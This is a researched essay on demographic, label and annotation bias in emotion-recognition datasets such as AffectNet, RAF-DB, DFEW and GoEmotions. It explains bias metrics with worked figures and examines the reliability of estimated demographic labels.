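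Later research has weakened the case for a link between raised cheeks and genuine emotion. Jeffrey Girard's work at Carnegie Mellon University, summarised by Spice (2021) in *"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All*, found that raised cheeks seem to indicate how strong a smile is rather than whether the person is happy. Miller, Krumhuber and Dawel found in *Observers Perceive the Duchenne Marker as Signaling Only Intensity for Sad Expressions* that viewers read raised cheeks in a sad face as a sign of stronger emotion, but not of more genuine emotion.

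Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025), in *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, call the wrinkles an unreliable sign because people can produce them on purpose. They tracked reflective markers on the faces of 45 volunteers, who first watched comedy scenes or videos of happy people and then posed a smile while looking at a photograph of one. The posed smiles were larger and faster than the spontaneous ones. An auditor of photographs cannot use speed to tell them apart, because a still image does not show it.

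The cheek criterion can therefore misclassify smiles in both directions. If raised cheeks come with strong smiles, and posed smiles tend to be larger, many broad studio grins will pass as genuine. The criterion will also count many polite smiles as posed. *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient*, a study of medical students in seven-minute consultations, found that raised lip corners came with cheek or eyelid movement only 50.42% of the time. An auditor using the criterion would call about half of the students' smiles posed, even though they were part of an ordinary conversation.

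*Gaze allocation and evaluations of dynamic smiles following angry versus neutral expressions* still treats the muscle around the eye as harder to control at will, but adds that observers also judge a smile by what happened just before it. Photographs scraped from the internet seldom show that earlier moment.

However, the audit's findings do not depend on the smile criterion alone. Even in the extreme case where only the images labelled happy contain smiles and the audit wrongly counted all of them as posed, the posed share would still be large, at about 34% in the AffectNet sample and 21% in the RAF-DB sample.

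The other criteria probably miss more posed images than they wrongly include. An auditor can recognise a famous actor but not an unknown one. AffectNet is distributed as cropped faces, which leaves little background to inspect. A tourist grinning for a friend's camera in the sun is posing, but would count as spontaneous if the cheeks were raised. Conversely, a spontaneous laugh in front of a white wall would count as posed. Khan and Stinson do not report checking how often two people applying the criteria would agree, so the figures are best read as rough estimates.

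A posed photograph also differs from a posed laboratory recording. Li and colleagues had trained coders mark the muscle movements (action units) in a sample of RAF-DB and compared them with those in CK+, the mostly posed laboratory dataset. The scraped expressions were much more varied. For each of the six basic emotions except happiness, at least one action unit differed in frequency by 40 percentage points or more between the two datasets. Smiles in the scraped photographs closely resembled laboratory smiles, perhaps because many of them were made for a camera or because smiles vary less than other expressions.

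Camera smiles suit a program that sorts holiday photographs, but a system that monitors drivers will rarely see one.

### Films as a substitute for real life

Khan and Stinson count all film acting as posed, but the makers of film datasets defend its use. In *Static Facial Expressions In The Wild*, a collection of 700 still frames from AFEW, Dhall, Goecke and colleagues concede that film sets are somewhat controlled but argue that films are still much more realistic than laboratory recordings. The features they cite, such as varied lighting and partly hidden faces, do not show that the expressions are realistic. According to Khan and Stinson, AFEW's makers go further and accept skilled actors' performances as a substitute for spontaneous emotion because real-life data is scarce.

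Jiang, Zong and colleagues (2020) built *DFEW*, a dataset of 16,372 clips from more than 1,500 films. They reason that films imitate life, so actors' faces should show the expressions that occur in life, but they do not test this by comparing the clips with spontaneous footage.

The premise has some merit. Film actors have a story and other actors to respond to, and in the German radio studies, actors who had such context came close to the original speakers. But film actors also have to make feelings clear to an audience, as Khan and Stinson point out. They add that screen acting can carry gender and racial stereotypes. Their evidence that untrained people perform more convincingly than actors comes from one of the radio studies, which tested voices, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true of faces.

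The way Jiang and colleagues chose their clips probably makes the expressions clearer still, as screening does in laboratory datasets. They hired dozens of students to cut out scenes that contained one of the six basic emotions or a neutral face, taking at most 20 clips per film. Ten annotators then labelled each clip. Most researchers use only the 12,059 clips on which more than six of the ten agreed, which leaves out about a quarter of the collection.

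Films also repeat the same faces. The first release of AFEW had 957 clips from 37 films. Goecke (2011) explains in *Acted Facial Expressions In The Wild* that the team deliberately chose films with the same actors. The Harry Potter series, for example, let them study how a person's expressions change with age.

Developers still train current software on acted film clips. *OpenAHBU* (2026), an open-source toolkit for analysing faces, was trained to recognise emotion in video on DFEW and two similar datasets, FERV39k and MAFW. MAFW combines film and television scenes with short online videos and includes clips from DFEW and AFEW, so some performances may appear in more than one of the toolkit's training sets.

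### Why happy and neutral faces dominate

The mix of emotions differs greatly across the four datasets below. The neutral count for RAF-DB comes from *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* (2019), and the AffectNet column leaves out the images without an emotion label.

| Label | AffectNet (web search) | RAF-DB (Flickr) | FER2013 (web search) | DFEW (films) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
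| Happy | 45.8% | 38.8% | 25.0% | 20.6% |
| Neutral | 25.2% | 20.9% | 17.3% | 22.5% |
| Sad | 9.2% | 16.0% | 16.9% | 16.7% |
| Angry | 8.8% | 5.7% | 13.8% | 18.5% |
| Surprised | 5.1% | 10.6% | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| Fearful | 2.6% | 2.3% | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| Disgusted | 1.7% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Contemptuous | 1.6% | no such label | no such label | no such label |

In AffectNet, happy faces made up 27% to 33% of the search results for each of the other emotions. Only 4% of the results for fear were fearful faces. Neutral faces made up 14% to 20% of the results for every emotion, although the team did not search for them.

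If people prefer to publish cheerful pictures, the excess of happy faces comes from the source of the images. But Mollahosseini and colleagues also suggest that expression data is skewed because some expressions are more common in life. If this alone explained the skew, the dataset would reflect reasonably well how often each emotion will appear when a system is used.

Happy faces make up only about a fifth of DFEW, a dataset of film clips, little more than angry faces do, because film plots rely on conflict and grief. The large share of happy faces in AffectNet and RAF-DB therefore comes at least partly from what people upload. Disgust is still scarce in DFEW, though. Jiang and colleagues paid students extra for clips of disgust and fear but ended up with only 146 clips of disgust, nearly half of them shorter than two seconds. Disgust may be rare in films as well as in photographs, and brief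 when it does appear. Annotators also confuse it with anger: when one AffectNet annotator chose disgust, the other chose anger 13.1% of the time.

Some datasets use internet videos of people reacting to something to try to capture spontaneous expressions. *Aff-Wild2* (2018) used "reaction" as its main YouTube search term, and most of the reactions it collected were positive. These expressions may be spontaneous, but the people in the videos usually chose to be on camera, and someone decided that the result was worth publishing.

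The large share of fear in FER2013, an apparent exception, may come from the labelling method. People only checked the labels that FER2013's images got from their search words, while AffectNet's annotators chose a label without seeing the search phrase and rarely chose fear. FER2013's makers may also have used more search words for fear, which would raise its share.

Skewed labels distort test scores as well as training. Happy and neutral faces make up 71% of AffectNet's emotion labels, so a model can score well on a test set with the same skew while failing at most of the other emotions. Mollahosseini and colleagues trained a network on AffectNet without correcting the imbalance. It was 72% accurate on a test set with the same skew, but 54% when every emotion counted equally. For contempt, it scored 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

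## Which people appear in the data, and with which emotions

A dataset could have equal numbers of happy, angry and frightened faces and still show mostly young white people, or nearly all its angry faces could be men's. *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) calls the first problem representational bias, where some demographic groups make up too much or too little of the whole dataset. It calls the second stereotypical bias, where a group is over- or under-represented within particular emotion labels.

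A dataset can have representational bias without stereotypical bias, and the reverse. For example, if 900 photographs show men and 100 show women, and half of each group is angry and half happy, the representational bias is strong but there is no stereotypical bias, because gender does not predict the label. If instead 500 photographs show men, all angry, and 500 show women, all happy, the totals for gender and emotion are balanced, but a model could label every picture correctly by telling men from women and ignoring their expressions. Checking only the totals would miss this bias.

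The researchers knew nothing about the people in AffectNet, so to measure both biases they used FairFace, a program that predicts age, gender (male or female) and one of seven racial groups from a cropped face. All figures for the people in AffectNet are therefore estimates. The counts cover the 282,853 training images labelled neutral or with one of the six basic emotions.

### How many groups a dataset effectively contains

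| Group, as FairFace estimates it | Faces | Share of all faces | Share of angry faces | Share of happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 192,528 | 68.1% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Latino-Hispanic | 25,570 | 9.0% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Black | 20,506 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 18,444 | 6.5% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| East Asian | 16,464 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Indian | 5,337 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
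| Southeast Asian | 4,004 | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

AffectNet contains all seven groups, but that count is a poor measure of diversity because a single photograph is enough to add a group. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in a forest where one species is everywhere and the others are rare. Their solution is the effective number of species, which here becomes the effective number of groups:

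effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

In this formula, p is a group's share of the dataset, and the sum runs over all groups. The negated sum is the Shannon entropy, which measures the uncertainty about which group a randomly drawn face belongs to. If a dataset has k groups of equal size, the entropy is ln k and the effective number is k. The more one group dominates, the closer the effective number gets to 1.

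AffectNet nominally has seven racial groups, but the entropy of its racial distribution is 1.148 and the effective number of groups is 3.15. It is thus about as racially diverse as a dataset with three equal groups. It has 142,931 women and 139,922 men, so the effective number for gender is 2.00 out of 2.

The effective number mixes how many groups there are with how evenly they share the dataset. Shannon evenness isolates the second part by dividing the entropy by its highest possible value for the groups present:

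evenness = (−Σ p ln p) / ln(number of groups present)

It is 1 when all groups are the same size and approaches 0 when one group makes up almost all of the data. AffectNet scores 1.148 / 1.946 = 0.59 for race and 1.00 for gender.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend both measures in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* because some simpler ones fail on datasets with a single group. The imbalance ratio, for instance, compares the largest group with the smallest. JAFFE's performers are all women, so its largest and smallest groups are the same and the ratio indicates perfect balance. Evenness is undefined for JAFFE because its formula divides by ln 1, which is zero, but the effective number is correctly 1.

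All these measures treat equal groups as the ideal, which is debatable. FairFace's age categories include 0–2 years and 70 or over, and no real population has equal numbers of people in these two categories and in their twenties. *DSAP* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) therefore proposes an index that can compare a dataset with any reference population. The index is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the dataset and its share of the reference population, so identical populations score 1. Compared with a population of seven equal racial groups, AffectNet scores 0.46, so 54% of its images would have to show someone from another group to make the groups equal.

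When the researchers compared 20 face datasets with the world's 2021 age distribution instead of equal age groups, the datasets' age scores rose by only 0.063 on average. Most of the age bias therefore does not come from using equal groups as an unrealistic ideal. They did not repeat this for race, but AffectNet would still look unrepresentative against the world's population. The FairFace model labels 1.9% of AffectNet's faces Indian, while India has more than a sixth of the world's people.

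### How strongly a group is linked to an emotion

Women make up 50.5% of AffectNet, so a check of its totals would find almost no gender imbalance. The table below shows each emotion separately. The expected number is how many women there would be if they made up 50.5% of every emotion.

| Label | All faces | Women | Women's share | Women expected | Ducher's Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 24,765 | 6,962 | 28.1% | 12,514 | −0.44 |
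| Sad | 25,331 | 11,175 | 44.1% | 12,800 | −0.13 |
| Neutral | 74,566 | 33,708 | 45.2% | 37,680 | −0.11 |
| Disgusted | 3,787 | 1,733 | 45.8% | 1,914 | −0.09 |
| Surprised | 14,027 | 6,439 | 45.9% | 7,088 | −0.09 |
| Fearful | 6,339 | 3,117 | 49.2% | 3,203 | −0.03 |
| Happy | 134,038 | 79,797 | 59.5% | 67,732 | +0.18 |

Women are a minority in every category except happiness, and the overall gender balance exists only because nearly half of the images show happy faces. Without those images, women would make up 42% of the dataset. If a developer corrected the excess of happy faces by keeping equal numbers of images for each emotion, the dataset would be about 45% women, which would turn part of the stereotypical bias into representational bias.

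Cramér's V summarises such a table in one number. The calculation starts from chi-squared, which compares the observed count in each cell (a cell is one group with one emotion) with the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √[(χ² / n) / min(groups − 1, emotions − 1)]

Here n is the number of images, and the division keeps V between 0 (no link between group and emotion) and 1 (the strongest possible link). For gender in AffectNet, χ² is about 10,747. Dividing by 282,853 gives 0.038, and the smaller of 2 − 1 and 7 − 1 is 1, so V is the square root of 0.038, or 0.195. Anger and happiness account for 87% of the χ².

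Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call a Cramér's V below 0.1 weak and one between 0.1 and 0.3 medium, so AffectNet's gender bias, at 0.195, counts as medium. Many statisticians would call it small, because they count an association as small from 0.1 and medium only from 0.3. Both labels understate the imbalance among angry faces, where men outnumber women by more than two and a half to one.

Ducher's Z, a measure from biology, describes a single cell. Its formula depends on whether the group has too many examples or too few:

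- too many: Z = (observed − expected) / (largest possible − expected)
- too few: Z = (observed − expected) / (expected − smallest possible)

The largest possible count is the size of the group or of the emotion category, whichever is smaller. The smallest is usually zero, and is higher only when the group and the category are so large that they must overlap. Z ranges from −1, when the combination is as rare as possible, to +1, when it is as common as possible.

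For angry women, Z is (6,962 − 12,514) / 12,514, or −0.44, meaning there are 44% fewer angry women than expected. The largest possible count of happy women is 134,038, the total number of happy faces. The actual count exceeds the expected count by 12,065, out of a largest possible excess of 66,306, so Z is 12,065 / 66,306, or +0.18.

Race seems to have strong representational bias, and its stereotypical bias is roughly on the line between weak and medium. V for race is only 0.041, but V tends to be smaller when both variables have many categories, so Dominguez-Catena and colleagues lower their thresholds. With seven races and seven emotions, the line between weak and medium is 0.1 / √6, which is also 0.041.

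Some individual cells are much more skewed than the summary statistic V indicates. AffectNet has 680 angry East Asian faces where about 1,440 would be expected, and the resulting Z of −0.53 is more extreme than the one for angry women. This shortfall barely affects V because East Asian faces are rare in the dataset. A developer who wants to know how a system will treat a small minority should therefore look at the cells before the summary.

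The dataset contains 2,072 angry Middle Eastern faces, 28% more than the roughly 1,615 expected. Yet Z is only +0.03, because the formula compares this excess with what it would be if every Middle Eastern face in the dataset were angry. Z is therefore much more sensitive to underrepresentation of a small group than to overrepresentation, though overrepresentation may be the more offensive error.

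These links between gender and emotion may partly reflect real differences. *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases* (Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2021) cites some reports that women and men differ on average in how much emotion they show. But a web search does not sample daily life, so the dataset's 28% cannot be taken as the share of women among angry people. Labellers may also see anger more readily in some faces than in others. Even if the averages were accurate, a model that had learned to treat a woman's face as evidence of happiness could misread a furious woman as happy. When Dominguez-Catena and colleagues trained models on deliberately skewed versions of AffectNet, stereotypical bias carried over to the predictions more strongly than representational bias did.

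### Laboratory, web and film datasets compared

For their 2023 study of metrics, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues started from 55 face datasets and kept the 20 they could obtain that had real images and the six basic emotions. Eleven came from laboratories, seven from internet searches and two from films or television. The team ran FairFace on all 20.

The laboratory datasets had the most representational bias and the web datasets the least. The two screen datasets were in between, closer to the laboratory ones. Race was the most skewed attribute, followed by age, and gender was nearly balanced in every dataset except JAFFE. In each of three laboratory datasets, KDEF, WSEFEP and GEMEP, FairFace classified all the faces as a single racial group. The least biased web datasets, ExpW, MMAFEDB and RAF-DB, had at least 3.5 effective racial groups out of seven and 5.7 effective age groups out of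 nine.

Most laboratory datasets had almost no stereotypical bias, while most web datasets had weak or medium bias for age, race and gender, and gender bias was the worst. No dataset had strong bias by the study's thresholds.

A laboratory dataset has low stereotypical bias because of its recording plan. If every performer supplies the same number of pictures for each emotion, the same people appear under every label. For example, if 30 of 70 performers are women, women make up three-sevenths of the faces for each emotion. Every observed count then equals the expected count, so χ² and V are exactly zero. This holds for any group of performers, however narrow, so a V of zero is not evidence of diversity. In data scraped from the web, most people appear once, with one expression, so the people labelled "angry" can differ in makeup from those labelled "happy".

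Five laboratory datasets, CK, CK+, GEMEP, iSAFE and LIRIS-CSE, support this explanation. Each person in them appears with only some of the emotions, and they have as much stereotypical bias as the web datasets for age and race, though less for gender. Their small size makes accidental links between demographic groups and emotions more likely. GEMEP has ten actors, so one actor missing from one emotion noticeably changes that category's make-up. Statistical corrections exist for such accidents, but Dominguez-Catena and colleagues chose not to use them, because a model can learn an accidental link as easily as a systematic one.

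LIRIS-CSE contains recordings of twelve children reacting to videos. Researchers who record spontaneous expressions cannot ensure that every child will show every emotion, such as disgust. Posing makes a complete set possible but does not guarantee one. The expressions in CK+ are mostly posed, yet not every person in it shows every emotion.

Of the two screen datasets, SFEW (still frames from AFEW) had more stereotypical bias than CAER-S for all three attributes, and CAER-S had none for race. Two datasets are too few to support any general claim about films.

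Of the web datasets, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend ExpW, which has 91,793 images and relatively little bias of either kind. But six of its combinations of demographic group and emotion have a Z of −0.45 or lower, including angry East Asian faces, angry Indian faces, surprised Indian faces and frightened people in their fifties. AffectNet also underrepresents angry East Asian faces, and surprised Indian ones (Z of −0.36). The datasets may share these gaps because of what people publish and what search engines return. Systematic errors by FairFace, which was used to label demographic groups in both datasets, may also contribute.

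The *DSAP* study compared the same 20 datasets to see whether they complement each other. The web datasets had very similar demographics. On the similarity index, which runs from 0 to 1, any two of them scored above 0.81 for age, 0.94 for gender and 0.80 for race. They scored above 0.74 when the researchers divided people into 126 groups by all three attributes. A developer who merges several web datasets will therefore get many more pictures of much the same population. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also warn that datasets built from web searches may contain some of the same images.

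Each laboratory dataset covers a narrower range of people than the web datasets do, but some include people whom the web datasets mostly miss. LIRIS-CSE has children, iSAFE has Indian participants and JAFFE has Japanese women. The common claim that scraped data is more diverse is therefore true of single datasets but less true of collections of them.

### What estimated labels can support

These comparisons depend on FairFace, a program trained on 108,501 Flickr photographs that paid online workers had labelled by apparent race, gender and age. According to *Biased Heritage*, it is more than 92.0% accurate for gender and more than 75.4% accurate for race across several datasets, but less accurate for age.

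The program made some obvious mistakes. It labelled some people in iSAFE as non-Indian, although the dataset includes only Indian people by design, and some in JAFFE as Southeast Asian. Other results matched the datasets' own records. It labelled the children in LIRIS-CSE as children, and its gender split for Oulu-CASIA, a laboratory dataset that is 73.8% male, was about right. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues argue that because they used the same program for every dataset, its biases affect all the profiles in a similar way. This helps with comparisons, but the errors may still differ between datasets, since a program trained on Flickr photographs may do better on web pictures than on grey laboratory images from 1998.

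Errors of this size could not easily produce AffectNet's gender pattern. If women really made up 50.5% of its angry faces, FairFace would have to mislabel 44% of the angry women as men, and no angry men as women, to arrive at 28%. Its general error rate is at most 8%. Random errors at that rate would hide some of the bias, and the true share of women among angry faces would be about 24%. Errors could explain the pattern only if FairFace were far worse on angry faces than on others, for example because lowered brows made it more likely to label a face as male. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report its accuracy for faces in general and not for each expression, so this remains possible, but the effect would have to be very large.

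The figures for small racial groups are much less reliable. If FairFace mistook only 1% of AffectNet's white faces for Southeast Asian ones, those errors would account for about 1,900 of the 4,004 faces in the Southeast Asian group. FairFace could also be missing half of the angry East Asian faces, since up to a quarter of its race labels are wrong and the errors may cluster in particular groups. It is safe to conclude that white faces dominate AffectNet, but the Z scores for its rarest groups are better treated as reasons to check the images by hand.

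A more basic objection is that a face does not reveal someone's gender or race. FairFace has no category for people who are neither male nor female, and it sorts everyone into one of seven races. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that even self-reported identity is complicated for many people. They defend using apparent gender and race because an emotion recognition system also has only the face as input, so it can treat people differently only by how they look. This is a sound reason to use appearance when predicting how a model will behave, and apparent race may even be the better measure for that purpose. But appearance can't establish whether a community took part in a dataset, because only the participants could say which communities they belong to.

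### Age, ethnicity and language across the field

Researchers can avoid estimated labels by using only what dataset makers report, but these reports are often incomplete. Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla reviewed 130 emotion datasets published from 1996 to 2020, of which 55 contained only sound, 48 only images or video, and 27 both. The participants' gender was available for 94 datasets, an age range for 49, and some information about ethnicity or race for 53.

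In the typical dataset, about half of the participants were men, and this proportion had not changed reliably over the years. But the review counted men and women overall, not within each emotion, so AffectNet would also have appeared balanced.

Age was much more skewed. On average, the youngest participant in a dataset was 20 and the oldest 45. Adults aged 20 to 39 appeared in more datasets than any other age group, and children and people over 65 appeared in the fewest. These counts overstate the datasets' age coverage, because Saakyan and colleagues counted an age group as covered if the reported age range overlapped it at all. A dataset with 49 students and one 66-year-old professor would count as including seniors.

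Representation was most unequal by ethnicity. White people appeared in 33 of the datasets that gave figures and made up 81% of the participants in them on average. Asian people appeared in 31, with an average share of 63%, because a number of datasets come from Asian countries and include almost nobody else. Black and Latino people each appeared in only eight datasets, with average shares of 9% and 7%, and neither group was ever the majority. The reviewers had to sort vague descriptions such as "Caucasian" into four broad groups, so finer differences were lost.

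For speech, language matters at least as much as appearance. Of 60 languages reported for the speech datasets, 42 were Indo-European, the family that includes English, German and Hindi, and 11 were Mandarin or another form of Chinese. A few came from the Japonic, Semitic, Turkic, Dravidian and Uralic families. None of the languages listed belongs to the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba.

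*Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) covers 26 laboratory datasets with 1,121 participants in total, including recordings of body movement and brain activity. All but one of the reported mean ages were between 20 and 30, probably because research groups recruit their own students. Only one dataset had a wide age range, 5 to 75, and its youngest and oldest groups made up 2.8% and 5.5% of its participants.

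CK+ has been described as the most widely used dataset of facial expressions. Its participants were 69% female, 81% Euro-American and 13% African American. These shares probably describe all 210 people filmed, not only the 123 whose videos are in the dataset. The makers of its predecessor warned in 2000 that facial expressions vary with sex, age and race, and called for large and diverse samples.

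Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga also looked for disability and mental health, and found that almost no dataset mentions them. Depression and schizophrenia can flatten a person's expressions, and Parkinson's disease can change the melody of speech. The makers of SEED, a collection of brain recordings, used a personality questionnaire to choose participants and left out introverted people and people with unstable moods, because their system had trouble reading those people's signals. This probably made the system look more accurate, but it also removed some of the people a mental health application would have to serve. FairFace could not have detected their absence, because the traits they were excluded for do not show on a face.

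Gaya-Morey and colleagues' benchmark is newer and counts images instead of participants. In the 24 face datasets they could obtain, 55% of the images show people aged 20 to 40, 21% show people aged 40 to 60, 17% show people under 18, and only 7% show people over 60. The researchers used a program to estimate ages that the datasets' makers had not recorded, and took the median estimate for anyone who appeared in several images.

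The 7% figure is probably too high for ordinary training data, because the researchers deliberately included datasets made for particular age groups, such as ElderReact, which contains only older people, and Lifespan, whose participants are aged 18 to 93. A developer who trains only on AffectNet or FER2013 doesn't have this additional data. The specialised datasets are also hard to use as substitutes, because they are small and often lack some emotions. Lifespan, for example, has no frightened faces and only seven disgusted ones.

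White participants predominate in most of the benchmark's datasets whose makers recorded ethnicity, which is consistent with the two reviews. BU-4DFE, one of the more mixed datasets, has 62 white, 28 Asian, 8 Black and 3 Latino participants.

### Reddit comments and their unseen authors

Representational bias is harder to see in text because a written comment shows neither a face nor a voice. The Reddit comments in GoEmotions date from 2005 to January 2019. Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit leans towards young men. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) makes the same point about Reddit.

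Demszky and colleagues tried to keep the data from reinforcing what they call general and emotion-specific language biases. They dropped forums with too little variety of sentiment and capped the number of comments from popular forums, which left 482 forums. They read the comments that contained words for ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability and removed the offensive ones. They also replaced people's names and religious terms with placeholders in the released text.

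These steps balance topics and emotions and remove abuse, but they don't balance the people who wrote the comments. Capping the large forums stops any one community from dominating, yet if men write most of the comments in most forums, they will still write most of the sample. The dataset also gives no age or gender for any writer, whereas a program can at least guess these from the images in a face dataset. As a result, nobody can calculate an effective number of groups or tell whether young men wrote most of the angry comments and women most of the grateful ones.

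The closest substitute for demographic records is what Reddit users say about themselves. In r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong, many writers give their age and gender. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) extracted these details from 33,421 posts. The median age was 22, and half of the writers were between 19 and 26. Men and women had similar ages. This supports the claim that Reddit users are young, but the sample covers only people who chose to give their age in one forum about personal conflicts.

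Software that reads such disclosures makes errors similar to FairFace's. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole* (2026) found age and gender for 105,376 of the forum's 2,441,511 users, or about 4%. The researchers checked the results by hand and found many false positives. For example, the software had read "I'm 24" as a man aged 24, because men often give their gender and age as "m" followed by a number. This error labels people of unknown gender as men, so it does not cancel out over many users, and an unchecked count would exaggerate the bias it was meant to measure. Users who gave their details were also slightly more active than the others, so even correct labels do not describe a random sample.

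Researchers can avoid that problem by surveying people directly. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) is based on answers from 5,022 US adults, selected so that nearly everyone had a chance of being included. In that survey, 26% of adults said they used Reddit, up from 18% four years earlier, according to Slashdot's *New Research Finds America's Top Social Media Sites*. People under 30 were far more likely to use it than older people, according to MediaPost's *It's A Social Dilemma* (2025).

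These figures include users who only read Reddit and so cannot appear in GoEmotions, which consists of comments. They also leave out people who write on Reddit from outside the United States. Reddit has grown quickly since the last GoEmotions comment appeared in 2019, so its present users may differ considerably from the dataset's commenters.

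## Who decides the label

The counts of angry men and happy women depend on how the emotion labels were chosen. For an acted recording, the research team usually chooses the label before the performance, so it doesn't match the emotion listeners hear if the actor fails to convey the intended one. For a scraped photograph, annotators choose the label afterwards. They can be influenced by who is in the picture, and they cannot ask that person what he or she felt.

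### What actors intend and what raters perceive

CREMA-D records both the emotion each actor was asked to express and the emotion raters perceived, so it shows how far the two differ. In *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, Cao, Cooper and colleagues had raters judge 90 clips each: 30 with only the voice, 30 with only the face and 30 with both. Most clips (95%) had more than seven raters. Raters named the intended emotion 40.9% of the time from the voice, 58.2% from the face and 63.6% from both, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six emotional states. They recognised neutral clips best and sad ones worst. They recognised anger and happiness well from the voice or the face alone, but needed both for disgust and fear.

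A team that trains a speech system on CREMA-D has to choose between the emotion the actor intended and the emotion listeners perceived. If it uses the intended labels, about six in ten of the voice-only judgements contradict them. If it uses the perceived labels, the system learns to label speech as listeners did, even where they missed sadness that the actor intended. The mismatch does not show whether the acting or the listening was at fault.

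Perceived labels also depend on what the raters could see and hear. *Stimulus Modality Matters* points out that IEMOCAP's annotators watched video with sound, while MSP-Podcast's raters only heard speech, and treats the question of which kind of label suits speech systems better as open. A speech model trained on IEMOCAP learns to reproduce judgements that may have depended on facial expressions, which are missing from its input.

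The situation around an expression also affects how people label it. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, raters judged photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, with and without the scenario, and the emotions they inferred varied with the context. Annotators of a cropped photograph from the web have no scenario to go by. The actors did not use one standard face per emotion either, and portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise, out of 13 emotion categories, with moderate consistency.

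### The same facial movements on men and women

Annotation bias means that labellers systematically give different labels to the same expression depending on who shows it. Counts alone cannot reveal it. Women may have more "happy" labels because they smile more in the pictures, or because annotators see happiness more readily in their faces. To separate these explanations, Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, compared men and women whose faces moved in the same way. They call happiness labels unbiased if

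P(happy | action units, man) = P(happy | action units, woman)

They used action units 6 (raised cheeks) and 12 (raised lip corners), which a program called OpenFace marked as present or absent. They first checked OpenFace on 24,600 EmotioNet images that experienced coders had labelled. It was about 86% accurate for unit 6 and 89% for unit 12, and its accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women. Where a dataset did not record gender, a second program estimated it.

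The two laboratory datasets were KDEF, with 980 frontal photographs of 70 people, and the Chicago Face Database (CFD), with 1,207 photographs. The table gives the share of faces labelled happy.

| Dataset | Men, both units | Women, both units | Men, lip corners only | Women, lip corners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% | too few images | too few images |
| CFD (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% | 38.3% | 48.7% |
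| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% | 66.3% | 77.0% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% | 82.2% | 86.8% |
| AffectNet (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% | 60.8% | 72.5% |

In all three scraped datasets, women were significantly more likely than men to be labelled happy when they made the same facial movements, and men were more likely to be labelled angry. Neither laboratory dataset had a significant gap between men and women. Younger people were more often labelled happy than older people. Chen and Joo found no systematic bias by race, but the datasets contain too few people from minority groups for a firm conclusion.

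They attribute the difference between laboratory and web datasets to expert vetting, since untrained annotators label most scraped images. But the laboratory results are weak evidence. Among CFD faces with only the lip corners raised, the gap between men and women is 10.4 percentage points, almost the same as in ExpW, and it is not significant because CFD is so small. The labels in KDEF and CFD also come mainly from the expressions people were asked to show, so annotators had little chance to treat men and women differently.

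### What action units fail to hold constant

Chen and Joo argue that because OpenFace makes as many errors on men as on women, any remaining gap between the two must come from the annotators. This does not follow if women smile more often than men in the pictures.

Suppose that 56% of the women and 39% of the men in a dataset really smile, the shares labelled happy among AffectNet's neutral and basic-emotion images. A program detects smiles with 89% accuracy for both, and annotators label every real smile happy and nothing else. Among the faces the program marks as smiling, 91% of the women but only 84% of the men are really smiling, because fewer men smile and false alarms therefore make up more of their detected smiles. This produces a gap of 7 points even with perfect annotators. In AffectNet, the measured gap among all faces with raised lip corners is 8 points.

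This calculation predicts a gap of about 6 points among faces marked as not smiling, but the gap is 3.4 points in AffectNet and absent in RAF-DB. Even so, it shows that detection errors could account for much of the measured bias. It could also explain why the laboratory datasets have no clear gap, since men and women in those datasets pose smiles about equally often.

Annotators are probably biased to some degree. Chen and Joo cite psychological research in which observers judged women's faces happier than men's even when the smiles were equally intense. The size of the bias in scraped datasets is less certain than it looks in the table.

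Recording a unit as present or absent also groups a faint smile with a broad grin. Chen and Joo partly deal with this by using the measured intensity of each unit, and gender still helped predict the label. But the two units leave out brows, head position, make-up and beards, all of which annotators can see. In an experiment that Chen and Joo cite, editing a photograph to remove a beard or add lipstick made a smile-detection model more likely to detect a smile. Showing such edited photographs to human annotators would be a cleaner test than comparing photographs of different people, because the muscle movements would be identical.

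### Correcting the labels or the training

AffectNet also contains about 540,000 images labelled by a model trained on the hand labels, and these labels show the same bias. Among faces with neither action unit, the model labelled 23.6% of women and 15.1% of men as happy, compared with 12.5% and 8.6% in the hand-labelled images.

Chen and Joo tested this by training a network on ExpW and running it on CFD faces, balanced so that 36.3% of each gender were happy. The network classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. The researchers then randomly relabelled some of ExpW's happy women as unhappy and some of its unhappy men as happy, until both genders had the same share of happy labels for each combination of units. A network trained on these labels classified 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men as happy. The relabelled training set also had equal numbers of men and women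 for each combination, so part of the improvement may come from that balance.

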